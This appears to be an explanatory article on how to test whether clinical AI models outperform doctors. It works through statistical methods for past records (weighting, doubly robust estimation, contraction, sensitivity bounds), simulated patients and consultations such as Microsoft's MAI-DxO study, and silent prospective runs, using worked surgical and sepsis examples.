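Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied 216 patients at a Turkish hospital who had bled from a burst brain aneurysm. Within two weeks of such a bleed, part of the brain can lose its blood supply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk of this complication from the same written data, first using day 1 alone, then adding day 3, then day 5. A separate panel, which didn't see the predictions, found that 60 patients had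 developed the complication and 141 had not. It couldn't classify the other 15, who were among the sickest.

The table shows how well each of them ranked the patients by risk, measured by AUROC. Some of the specialists' figures were calculated from the published differences.

| Data available | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Model, exact percentages | Model, four bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
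| Days 1 and 3 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.709 | 0.688 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.724 |

The study tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the model is worse than the specialists by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 0.10, which is generous when guessing scores 0.5 and the specialists scored about 0.73. With exact percentages, the model passed at all three stages.

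But the specialists had to choose one of four bands, such as 26–50%, while the model could give any whole percentage. If the model gives 45% to a patient who develops the complication and 30% to one who doesn't, it has ranked them correctly. A specialist who puts both in the 26–50% band ties them, which counts as half a correct ranking. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's answers into the same four bands, it still passed at the two later stages but failed on day 1. On that day it was 0.058 behind the first specialist (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.109), so it did worse than that specialist when both used the same scale.

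The model made fewer of the most dangerous mistakes, rating 3% to 12% of the patients who developed the complication as low risk, depending on the stage, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. But it also rated only 30.5% of the patients who stayed well as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists, so it was more cautious with both groups and no better at telling them apart.

Ay and colleagues also included the kind of control the psychology studies suggest. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan reached 0.716, and the model was not reliably better than it at any stage. The model's apparent improvement by day 5 was also doubtful, because 16 of the 60 patients had already shown signs of the complication by then. Excluding them lowers the model's day 5 figure from 0.747 to 0.710.

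GPT-5.5 is a general model that wasn't trained to imitate these specialists, but researchers could use the same test on one that was. The remaining weakness is that doctors may have foreseen the complication in some patients and prevented it with treatment, so a correct warning about those patients would count as a false alarm.

### Predicting something that doctors partly decide

That weakness is greater when doctors help determine the outcome. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, predicted whether children with heart conditions would stay in a London hospital for more than three days. They trained a small language model, BioClinical-BERT, on hospital records, and it was more accurate overall than a panel of six clinicians on the same 50 patients.

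How long a child stays in hospital depends on how ill the child is and on when a doctor agrees to discharge them. If one ward tends to keep children over the weekend, a model can learn this from the records and predict the stay correctly, even if it has learned nothing more about heart disease. The result therefore shows that the model predicted the hospital's behaviour better than the panel did, which is useful for planning beds but is weak evidence of better medical judgment.

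Rigny and colleagues also ran a different type of model, a random forest, on 1,052 new admissions over six months without using its predictions in care. It was 88% accurate on past records but 78% accurate on the new admissions, so even for a simple prediction, testing on past records can overstate how accurate a model will be on new patients.

### When the model would have chosen differently

For treatment decisions, the record shows the result of the model's choice only if the doctor made the same choice. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return. Outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions are called selective labels. Withdrawal of life support is an extreme medical example.

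Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 referred patients and knows whether each had a good outcome after a year. The model would have made the same choice as the surgeon for 800 of them, of whom 600 did well. It would have chosen differently for the other 200, of whom 120 did well under the surgeon's choice. The surgeons' success rate is (600 + 120)/1,000 = 72%.

The model would also have achieved the 600 good outcomes, assuming that the same surgeons carried out its choices. Nobody knows how the other 200 patients would have fared. If all of them had done badly, the model's success rate would be 60%, and if all had done well, it would be 80%. These worst-case bounds hold without any assumption about how doctors chose, but here they are too wide to show whether the model or the surgeons did better.

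The gap between the bounds always equals the share of patients on whom the model and the surgeons disagree. More records don't narrow it. With a million patients and the same proportions, the range would still be 60% to 80%. A model that disagreed with the surgeons on only 2% of patients would have a range only two percentage points wide, but it also couldn't beat the surgeons by more than two points.

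### Weighting the patients who got the model's option

To narrow the range, researchers have to use some patients' outcomes to estimate those of others. Looking only at the 800 patients on whom the model and the surgeons agreed could make the model appear better than it is, because these may have been the easier patients. Their success rate was 75%, compared with the surgeons' overall rate of 72%.

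Inverse probability weighting corrects for this. Suppose that, of the 1,000 patients, the model recommends surgery for the 800 without heart disease and waiting for the 200 with it.

| | No heart disease | Heart disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Surgeon chose the model's option | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 |
| Good outcomes among these | 576 | 24 | 600 |
| Weight for each of these patients | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | |
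| Estimated good outcomes under the model | 640 | 60 | 700 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how likely the surgeons were to make the choice they made for each patient, given what the record contains.
2. Keep only the patients who received the option the model recommends.
3. Divide each of their outcomes by the probability from step 1, then average over all 1,000 patients.

As a formula, the estimated success rate is

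V = (1/n) × Σ 1[aᵢ = m(xᵢ)] × yᵢ / e(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is patient i's record, aᵢ is the surgeon's choice, m(xᵢ) is the model's choice, and yᵢ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't, and e(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability from step 1.

Each of the 80 heart patients who waited therefore counts as 2.5 patients. The estimate for the model is then 70%, below the surgeons' 72%. The shortcut had put the model ahead because it included too few heart patients, who fared badly under the model's option.

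The method assumes that, among patients with the same record, the surgeons' choices were unrelated to how the patients would have fared. It also requires accurate probabilities in step 1 and, for every kind of patient, some who received the model's option.

Those probabilities have to come from a second model that predicts what the surgeons would do. When there are two options, a pure imitator that always gives the most probable answer recommends what surgeons chose for at least half of similar patients, so no weight exceeds 2 if the probabilities are accurate. Larger weights arise when the model being tested recommends something surgeons seldom do, perhaps because of its pretraining. Past records are therefore least informative about the models that depart furthest from current practice.

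### Adding a prediction of the outcome

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a second model that predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome under each option. It starts with the predicted outcome of the model's choice for every patient. It then corrects that prediction using the patients who actually received that option:

V = (1/n) × Σ { ŷ(xᵢ, m(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = m(xᵢ)] × (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, m(xᵢ))) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ) },

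where ŷ is the predicted chance of a good outcome.

Suppose the predicted rate of good outcomes is right for patients without heart disease, at 80%, but too high for heart patients who wait, at 50% instead of 30%. The starting estimate is 640 + 100 = 740 good outcomes. Among the 80 heart patients who waited, the predicted number of good outcomes is 40 and the recorded number is 24. Multiplying the shortfall of 16 by the weight of 2.5 gives 40, and subtracting this from 740 brings the estimate back to 700.

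The doubly robust estimate is also correct when the weights are wrong but the outcome predictions are right. If an analyst wrongly believes that surgeons wait with 50% of heart patients, weighting alone gives 640 + 48 = 688 good outcomes. With correct outcome predictions, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the doubly robust estimate is 700 whatever the weights are. The method is called doubly robust because only the weights or the predictions need to be right. But both use only what is in the record, so neither corrects for frailty that the surgeon saw and the letter omitted.

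### When there are too few comparable patients

If surgeons had waited with only four of the 200 heart patients, each of the four would stand for 50 people. One patient's outcome would then change the model's estimated success rate by five percentage points.

If surgeons had operated on all 200, a doubly robust method would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from patients without heart disease to patients with it. Analysts sometimes leave out patients for whom one option was very rare. This makes the estimate more stable but limits it to the kinds of patients for whom surgeons used both options.

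Irreversible treatment makes the shortage worse. Someone with chronic headaches can try one painkiller for a month and another the next, which allows a comparison within the same person, but after an operation the comparison has to come from other people. The analyst also needs to classify patients by the surgeon's first decision. If a patient waits, gets worse after three weeks and then has surgery, the outcome should be counted under waiting. Moving such patients to the surgery group would leave mostly successes among those who waited.

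De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose filling such gaps with the experts' own judgment. They worked with a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Each call had only one decision, so they estimated agreement by training a model to predict the decisions and checking whether its predictions depended on many staff members or just a few. They used the staff's decision as the label where many staff appeared to agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere.

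Assuming that experts are right wherever they agree may help to train a useful model, but it can't test whether the model outperforms them. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree may share an error.

### Comparing stricter and more lenient experts

Differences between experts' habits are another source of evidence. If patients reach surgeons more or less at random, and one surgeon chooses to wait rather than operate more often than another, the first surgeon's records show how waiting turns out for some patients the second would have operated on.

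Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction, using judges who release defendants at different rates. In the surgical version, waiting takes the place of release, because it shows whether the patient recovers without an operation. Suppose surgeons A and B each see 100 patients. A waits with 80 of them, and 24 get worse. B waits with 60, and 15 get worse. To compare the model with B, a researcher would:

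1. take the 80 patients with whom A waited, all of whose outcomes are known;
2. have the model rank them by their risk of getting worse;
3. assign the 20 at highest risk to surgery, which leaves 60 waiting, the same number as for B;
4. count how many of those 60 got worse.

If the answer is 11, the model's selection did better than B's with the same number of operations. With the values used earlier (1.0 for recovering without surgery, 0.7 for immediate surgery and 0.6 for delayed surgery), the total is 83.6 for the model and 82.0 for B.

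Contraction can't test a model that would wait with more than 80 patients, because A waited with only 80 and the outcome of waiting is unknown for the rest. It also uses only A's patients, so the sample may be small. The 20 patients A operated on stay in the surgery group even if the model would have advised waiting. If A chose them because of something A saw in the consulting room, the model gets credit for A's insight. This matters less when the most lenient expert rarely chooses the option that hides the outcome.

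*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, using the nearly random assignment of judges. One of its simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The algorithm learned from what released defendants did, not from the judges' decisions, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on those decisions would beat the judges.

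*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and mentions later work that uses differences between decision-makers to calculate bounds. For example, A's records imply that between 24 and 44 of every 100 patients would get worse if everyone waited, depending on what would have happened to the 20 who had surgery. B's records give a range of 15 to 55. If the two groups of patients are alike, both ranges must contain the true figure, so it lies between 24 and 44. A surgeon who waited with 95 of 100 patients would narrow the range to five points.

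Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the assignment of judges to examine cases where judges overrode an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The same approach could show which surgeons depart from a model for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty, rather than out of habit.

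Medicine rarely meets the conditions for these methods. An emergency rota may assign patients to surgeons almost at random, but family doctors choose where to send planned referrals, often according to the patient's condition. The methods also require that the surgeons differ only in how readily they operate. If the surgeon who operates least also provides better follow-up care, waiting will look safer than it would be under other surgeons.

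### How strong an unrecorded feature would have to be

No calculation can remove the effect of a feature that nobody recorded, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their coma patients. A sensitivity analysis measures how large the effect of such a feature would have to be to change the conclusion.

By weighting, an estimated 70% of patients would have had a good outcome under the model, compared with 72% under the surgeons. This estimate assumes that the 120 heart patients who had surgery would have done as badly by waiting as the 80 who did wait, 30% of whom had a good outcome. But the surgeons may have operated on the sturdier patients and waited with the frailest. If more than about 47% of the sturdier patients would have done well by waiting, the model would be ahead. A researcher can judge whether a rate 17 percentage points above 30% is plausible, for instance by checking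 how much the outcome varies with the recorded feature that best predicts it.

A more general version limits how far an unrecorded feature can change the odds of a patient receiving an option. Suppose that, based on the record, a heart patient has a 40% chance of waiting, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the limit, Γ, is 2, the patient's true odds could be anywhere from half to double that, so the true chance is between 25% and 57%. The analyst finds the weights within these limits that are worst for the model and those that are best for it.

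| Limit on the effect of unrecorded features (Γ) | Model's possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 70.0% |
| 1.5 | 68.0% to 72.3% |
| 2 | 66.6% to 74.4% |
| No limit | 60.0% to 80.0% |

With no limit, the result is the same as the worst-case bounds. The surgeons' lead disappears at a Γ of about 1.5, so a fairly weak unrecorded feature could reverse the ranking. These ranges also leave out chance variation, which would widen them.

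Frailty could have a much larger effect than that. In the earlier example, when surgeons notice half of the frail patients, they choose to wait for 22% of all patients but for 90% of those whose frailty they notice. The odds of waiting are about 32 times as high in the second group. The model in that example beats the surgeons only if they notice fewer than one frail patient in six, and a sensitivity analysis can't determine what share they notice.

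### The AI Clinician

A well-known system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates these problems. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used US hospital records to train a system that chose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 dose combinations. The system learned from whether patients survived, so it did not purely imitate doctors.

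Komorowski and colleagues used a form of inverse probability weighting to estimate that the system's choices were better on average than the doctors'. In records from a separate group of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system recommended.

The mortality result has the same weakness as the 75% success rate among the 800 patients in the surgical example. Doctors give the sickest patients the largest doses. A system that recommends small doses will therefore match the doctors most often in patients who are less ill and would probably have survived anyway.

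The weighted estimate had a different problem, because a patient with sepsis needs many decisions in a row. To evaluate a whole course of treatment, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the decisions. If doctors choose the recommended dose 60% of the time at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, only 0.6% of patients, or 60 out of 10,000, receive the recommended treatment throughout. Even a large database may therefore contain little relevant evidence.

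Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warned about such small effective samples and about missing information that had influenced the doctors. They also advised researchers to check whether a system's recommendations make clinical sense. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) did this in a reply to the AI Clinician paper, where they examined the treatment the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy.

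Some of the original team later tested the system's safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made three of these kinds less often than doctors did, and there was no clear difference in the fourth. Clinical judgment determined what counted as hazardous, so the results show that the system made fewer recognised mistakes, but they don't show that more patients would survive.

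Researchers have since applied the approach to narrower questions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied when to add one drug, vasopressin. The study's rule recommended it for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment was closer to the rule's advice were less likely to die, even after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. A single decision like this leaves many more comparable patients than a long series of doses does.

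### Separating what a hospital would do from what would help

In *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT) treatment recommendation and outcome prediction*, Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025) model past decisions separately from patient outcomes, and so do not treat those decisions as the right answer. They work at Gillette, a Minnesota children's hospital that operates on children with walking difficulties, most of whom have cerebral palsy. They built two sets of models from 7,546 records of individual legs from 2,090 patients. One set estimates how likely the hospital would have been to perform each of 12 operations, a question they sum up as "What would Gillette do?". The other predicts how the patient would change with or without an operation.

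They needed both because the hospital's past results had been modest and had not improved over time. But operations that fitted its usual practice tended to turn out better than those that departed from it. This would happen if pooling removes individual mistakes, but it could also happen because typical patients benefit more from surgery.

Schwartz and Georgiadis then simulated different ways of deciding when to rotate the thigh bone, an operation meant to correct a twisted leg. They scored the results by how closely a child's walking resembles typical walking. Following the model of the hospital's practice alone didn't noticeably improve the score, and it led to more operations, partly because they had trained that model on equal numbers of treated and untreated legs. At its reported error rates, the model would recommend the operation for about 40% of legs, although surgeons had operated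 on only 25%. It therefore doesn't reproduce the majority's decision, and its failure is only weak evidence against pooling.

Requiring both models to favour the operation gave a better result.

| | Current practice | Both models favour surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Legs operated on | 26% | 15% |
| Average improvement, operated legs | 6 points | 12 points |
| Average improvement, other legs | 2 points | 2 points |

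The doubled improvement applies to a smaller, more carefully selected group. Averaged over all legs, the improvement rises only from about 3.0 to 3.5 points. The larger benefit would be avoiding two in every five operations without making the average result worse.

That benefit is a prediction from the same outcome model that chose which legs to operate on, so legs whose benefit the model overestimated were more likely to be selected and then to count as successes. Its predictions for individual legs were also imprecise, with a typical 90% prediction interval 25.5 points wide, while the threshold for recommending surgery was a gain of 7.5 points. Scoring the choices with a second outcome model, trained on different patients, would remove some of the bias caused by this selection.

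## Simulation: testing the test before using it on patients

Estimates from past records depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records themselves. Researchers can find out how much a false assumption matters by simulating patients, because they then know how each patient would fare under either option.

Artificial data of this sort test a study's method, while other simulations test the model itself. A disease simulator predicts how a patient's body would respond to a treatment, so researchers can use it to predict the results of the model's choices. In a simulated consultation, a model and a group of clinicians work through the same case, and researchers compare their answers.

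### Inventing patients to check the analysis

To make the frailty example a full test, we need to add an outcome under each option and an error that all the surgeons share. Suppose some patients' scans show a harmless finding that every surgeon takes as a reason to operate. The letters mention this finding but not frailty.

| Type of patient | Good year after surgery | Good year after waiting |
|---|---|---|
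| Sturdy | 80% | 50% |
| Frail | 30% | 60% |
| Harmless scan finding, frail or not | 50% | 80% |

The test then has seven steps:

1. Create the patients. Give each one a letter, decide separately whether they are frail, and draw two outcomes for them, one for surgery and one for waiting.
2. Create the surgeons. They intend to operate on everyone except the frail patients whose frailty they notice, and they always intend to operate when the scan shows the harmless finding. In 10% of cases they slip and do the opposite.
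3. Hide the outcomes that a hospital would never see. Keep the result of the option the surgeon chose and put the other in a sealed file. In a study of life support, record a death whenever doctors withdraw treatment, and seal the answer to whether the patient would have woken up.
4. Train the model on the letters and the decisions alone.
5. Run the planned analysis exactly as the real study will, and note whether its result would lead the researchers to declare that the model beats the surgeons.
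6. Open the sealed file and work out which of them really does better.
7. Repeat everything 2,000 times with new patients, then change the settings and start again.

In settings where the model is actually worse, the false-win rate is the share of runs that end in a declared win for the model. With 2,000 runs, a rate of 2.5% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

A small grid of scenarios is enough to begin with. The surgeons notice none, a quarter or half of the frail patients; the misleading scan affects nobody or 20% of patients; and the hospital has 1,000 or 10,000 records. Suppose the researchers plan to use inverse probability weighting and will declare a win if the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead is entirely above zero. The letters in this example come in only two forms, and the model learns to recommend surgery for both, so the researchers can calculate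 the results without running the simulation.

| Frail patients noticed | Misleading scans | Model's true lead (points) | Average estimated lead (points) | Wins declared, 1,000 records | Wins declared, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | +1.2 | +1.2 | 61% | over 99% |
| None | 20% | +0.4 | +0.4 | 10% | 57% |
| 25% | None | −0.6 | +1.9 | 78% | over 99% |
| 25% | 20% | −1.1 | +0.9 | 28% | 99% |
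| 50% | None | −2.4 | +3.0 | 95% | over 99% |
| 50% | 20% | −2.5 | +1.8 | 62% | over 99% |

The model really is better in the top two rows, so those wins are correct. Every win in the other four rows is false.

When surgeons notice half of the frail patients and no scans mislead them, 67.4% of their patients have a good year. Operating on everyone, as the model recommends, would give 65%. But the analysis estimates the model's success rate from the patients who had surgery, who were sturdier than average, so its estimate is 70.4%. The surgeons' skill causes this error, because the more frailty they notice, the sturdier the patients they operate on and the further ahead the model appears. Collecting more records makes the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

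A panel of surgeons who read only the letters would agree with the model in every case, so the model would win in all six rows.

If chance were the only source of error, a 95% interval would produce a false win in at most 2.5% of runs. A study team could therefore decide in advance to stop if the rate exceeds 5% in any setting that clinicians consider plausible. This study would fail that check unless the team had good evidence that surgeons hardly ever notice frailty. The team should also check how often the analysis detects a real win. With 1,000 records and misleading scans, it does so only 10% of the time, which makes the study hardly worth running.

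The plausible settings can come from the repeat examinations of real patients described earlier. A fuller grid would also vary the slips and give some surgeons a fixed preference for waiting.

Artificial data can show that an analysis fails, but passing is much weaker evidence that it works. A researcher who never thought of frailty would test only the top two rows and see no false wins. It would be sensible for someone other than the developer to choose the settings, preferably a surgeon who thinks the model is worse. The program also needs checking. If the analyst can see who is frail but the model can't, the estimated leads should match the true ones.

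### What it takes to trust a disease simulator

A disease simulator lets a researcher treat a virtual patient, then go back to the start and try the other option. That would remove the main obstacle to testing treatment decisions, provided the virtual patient responds as a real one would.

The best-known example is a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. The universities of Virginia and Padova developed it, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of some insulin-dosing programs. Its equations track how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, how it leaves through the tissues and urine, and how insulin changes several of these flows. The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They differ in traits such as sensitivity to insulin, so a dose that suits one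 may be dangerous for another.

There are good reasons to trust this simulator for that purpose. Much of its physiology comes from experiments in which researchers fed people labelled glucose and measured where it went, so it doesn't depend on which patients doctors chose to treat. A sensor can measure a real patient's glucose every few minutes, so researchers can check the simulator's predictions hundreds of times a day. They have found some errors, and later versions changed how the simulator handles low blood sugar and let insulin sensitivity vary over the day. The regulator also accepts the simulator only as a substitute for animal trials, not human ones.

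Little of this applies to the surgical referral. Nobody has equations for how a particular patient will recover from an operation, and each patient's outcome can be observed only once, a year later. A developer would probably build the simulator by fitting a second model to the hospital's records to predict the outcome from the letter and the chosen option.

If the surgical model learned from those same records, the simulator repeats their errors. In the earlier example, where surgeons notice half of the frail patients and no scans mislead them, the records show that 70.4% of patients did well after surgery and 56.8% after waiting. A simulator fitted to these records gives virtual patients the same chances, so operating on all of them looks better than the surgeons' 67.4%. This is the same false win as before, and simulating more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting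 the error.

Training and then testing the model in such a simulator adds the same bias as in Schwartz and Georgiadis's simulation, because the model learns to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

A better check is whether the simulator can reproduce the results of a randomised trial that wasn't used to build it. In the example, a trial would find that 65% of patients do well after surgery and 53% after waiting. The simulator's figures are too high for both options, but the difference between them is 13.6 percentage points, close to the trial's 12. Researchers who compared only the average benefit of surgery might conclude that the simulator works. They also need to compare the success rate under each option and the benefit for different kinds of patients. Surgery lowers a frail patient's chance of a good year by 30 percentage points, and a simulator built from the letters cannot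 represent this.

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Diagnosis is easier to simulate than treatment, because later tests often settle what was wrong with the patient. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of doctors with MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model through a diagnosis one step at a time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main results.

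| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. Each hard case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what is requested. If the file doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis.

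The right answer for each hard case is the final diagnosis that the journal published. Another language model scores the submitted diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. The published diagnosis is a much firmer reference standard than a panel's opinion about treatment. The standard for the emergency cases may be less firm. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes these cases as drawn from hospital records and closer in form to discharge summaries, so the answer is presumably what the hospital's doctors concluded. The underlying database, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), covers about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between 2011 and 2019.

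The checks in the 2025 version are reassuring about the risk that language models used as gatekeeper and judge would favour another language model. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also scored 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five, mostly because the judge had been too strict. Memory of the published cases is also unlikely to explain the results, since the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Bias from the made-up results is harder to rule out, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and may produce findings that look more like the textbook disease than a real patient's would.

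### How the physicians worked

The physicians' scores depended heavily on their working conditions. References alone raised their accuracy on the hard cases from 22% to 36%. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain took part, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window, could not look anything up and had no time limit. But the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

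Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor would normally refer one of these patients to a specialist. They ask whether it is fair to compare such a system with a single physician or with a whole hospital team. EconoTimes reports that the 2026 comparison included no specialist teams. The result is strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone on hard written cases, but it is little evidence of how the system would compare with a hospital where the patient sees the right specialist.

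The system's lead over physicians was 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the more typical ones. Journals choose cases for their difficulty and teaching value, so the smaller figure is a better guide to ordinary practice. Even that figure may overstate the system's lead. None of the patients in the 2025 version was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

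Ordering more tests doesn't explain MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians. In 2025, the researchers estimated that the physicians' tests and consultations cost an average of $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for about $2,400 per case.

MAI-DxO didn't learn from these physicians' decisions, and the language model inside it got its medical knowledge from general training. In the 2025 version, that model, OpenAI's o3, was right in 78.6% of the hard cases on its own and in 81.9% with the standard version of MAI-DxO. Most of the advantage over physicians therefore came from the general model. The study shows that a language model can outperform doctors at diagnosis, but it doesn't test whether a model can outperform the doctors it imitates.

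A hospital could adapt the design to compare the model with the surgeons whose decisions trained it. The gatekeeper would hold facts that the letters omit, such as frailty, and reveal them to anyone who asked. The researchers could then see whether the model asks for them. They would still need to know the right treatment for each patient, which published diagnoses can't provide.

### Giving several teams the same patient

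Simulated consultations also let several hospitals decide about the same patient, which rarely happens in ordinary care. For *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) presented the cases of 24 past patients to the cancer teams of four hospitals. The teams worked with or without a model's estimate of the risk of dying within a year of surgery, and with or without a structured summary of the case. The study mainly examined how clinicians felt about these tools and didn't test whether the model decides better than they do.

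Its list of decisions also shows the hospitals splitting the same way on two of the patients. Two hospitals proposed removing the right side of the colon for both patients, and the other two proposed immunotherapy for both, although each hospital had used a different tool for each patient. Two patients are too few to settle the cause, but the pattern looks more like local habit than an effect of the tools. A model trained on one hospital's decisions would have learned that hospital's preference.

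### Whether the results hold with real people

Written cases leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. Holm, Berner and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support in simulated free flap Re-exploration*, tested three language models on 30 invented cases in which transplanted tissue was losing its blood supply. Surgeons have to reopen the wound quickly or the tissue dies. Four specialists rated the models' clinical accuracy between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5 on average. But each case was a fixed snapshot, while on a real ward the colour of the tissue and the sound of its blood flow change by the hour. Holm and colleagues think their design probably favoured the models. The specialists also agreed less with one another about cases set after surgery, where the decision to reopen is less clear-cut. No surgeons answered the same cases, so the study can't show whether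 the models would have outperformed them.

Tests on real patients' records avoid some of these problems. In an earlier *Science* paper, from April 2026, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That 12-point lead is much smaller than the 33-point lead in Microsoft's emergency cases. The two studies used different models and different scoring, and o1 was already an old model by then, so we can't attribute the difference to simulation alone. The *Science* result does show that a model can still outperform physicians when it works from messy, real notes.

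Those notes came from staff who had already seen the patient and decided what was worth writing down. The researchers emphasised that the model worked from text alone, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until prospective studies have tested them.

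The most direct evidence about simulated patients is less encouraging, because tests with them did not predict a failure that occurred with human users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to consult a language model or to use any source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

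The models in that experiment date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own symptoms. Newer models may be better at drawing out what people leave unsaid. Still, the finding points to a weakness in Microsoft's design, which tests whether MAI-DxO can choose good questions but not whether it can get good answers from a person. The gatekeeper answers every precise question accurately and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer it.

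Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where it will assess people in the emergency waiting room, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The simulated emergency cases came from the same hospital, so a good result would show that the system works on real patients there, but not yet that it works at other hospitals.

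## Prospective studies: from silent runs to randomised trials

Evaluations based on past records or simulations rely on assumptions about how patients would have fared with a different treatment. In a prospective study, researchers fix the model and the analysis before the patients arrive. They can then record the model's advice without using it, have specialists judge it, or randomly choose which patients receive the treatment it recommends. Only random assignment directly shows how the advice affects patients.

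### Silent runs

To run the surgical model silently, a hospital would give it each referral letter on the day the letter arrives and store its recommendation with a time stamp. Nobody involved in the patient's care would see the recommendation, and the surgeon would decide as usual.

The model, its instructions and settings such as temperature must stay unchanged throughout the study. Otherwise a supplier could update the model halfway through, and nobody would know which version the results apply to. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends naming the model and prompt versions in the study protocol.

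The time stamp matters because models tend to adopt a doctor's opinion once they have seen it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, with and without an expert's reasoning. At least three of the model's proposed next steps matched the expert's in 20.3% of runs without that reasoning and 53.8% with it. When the doctor's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. A model that reads the surgeon's notes before it answers could therefore seem to have reached the surgeon's decision by itself.

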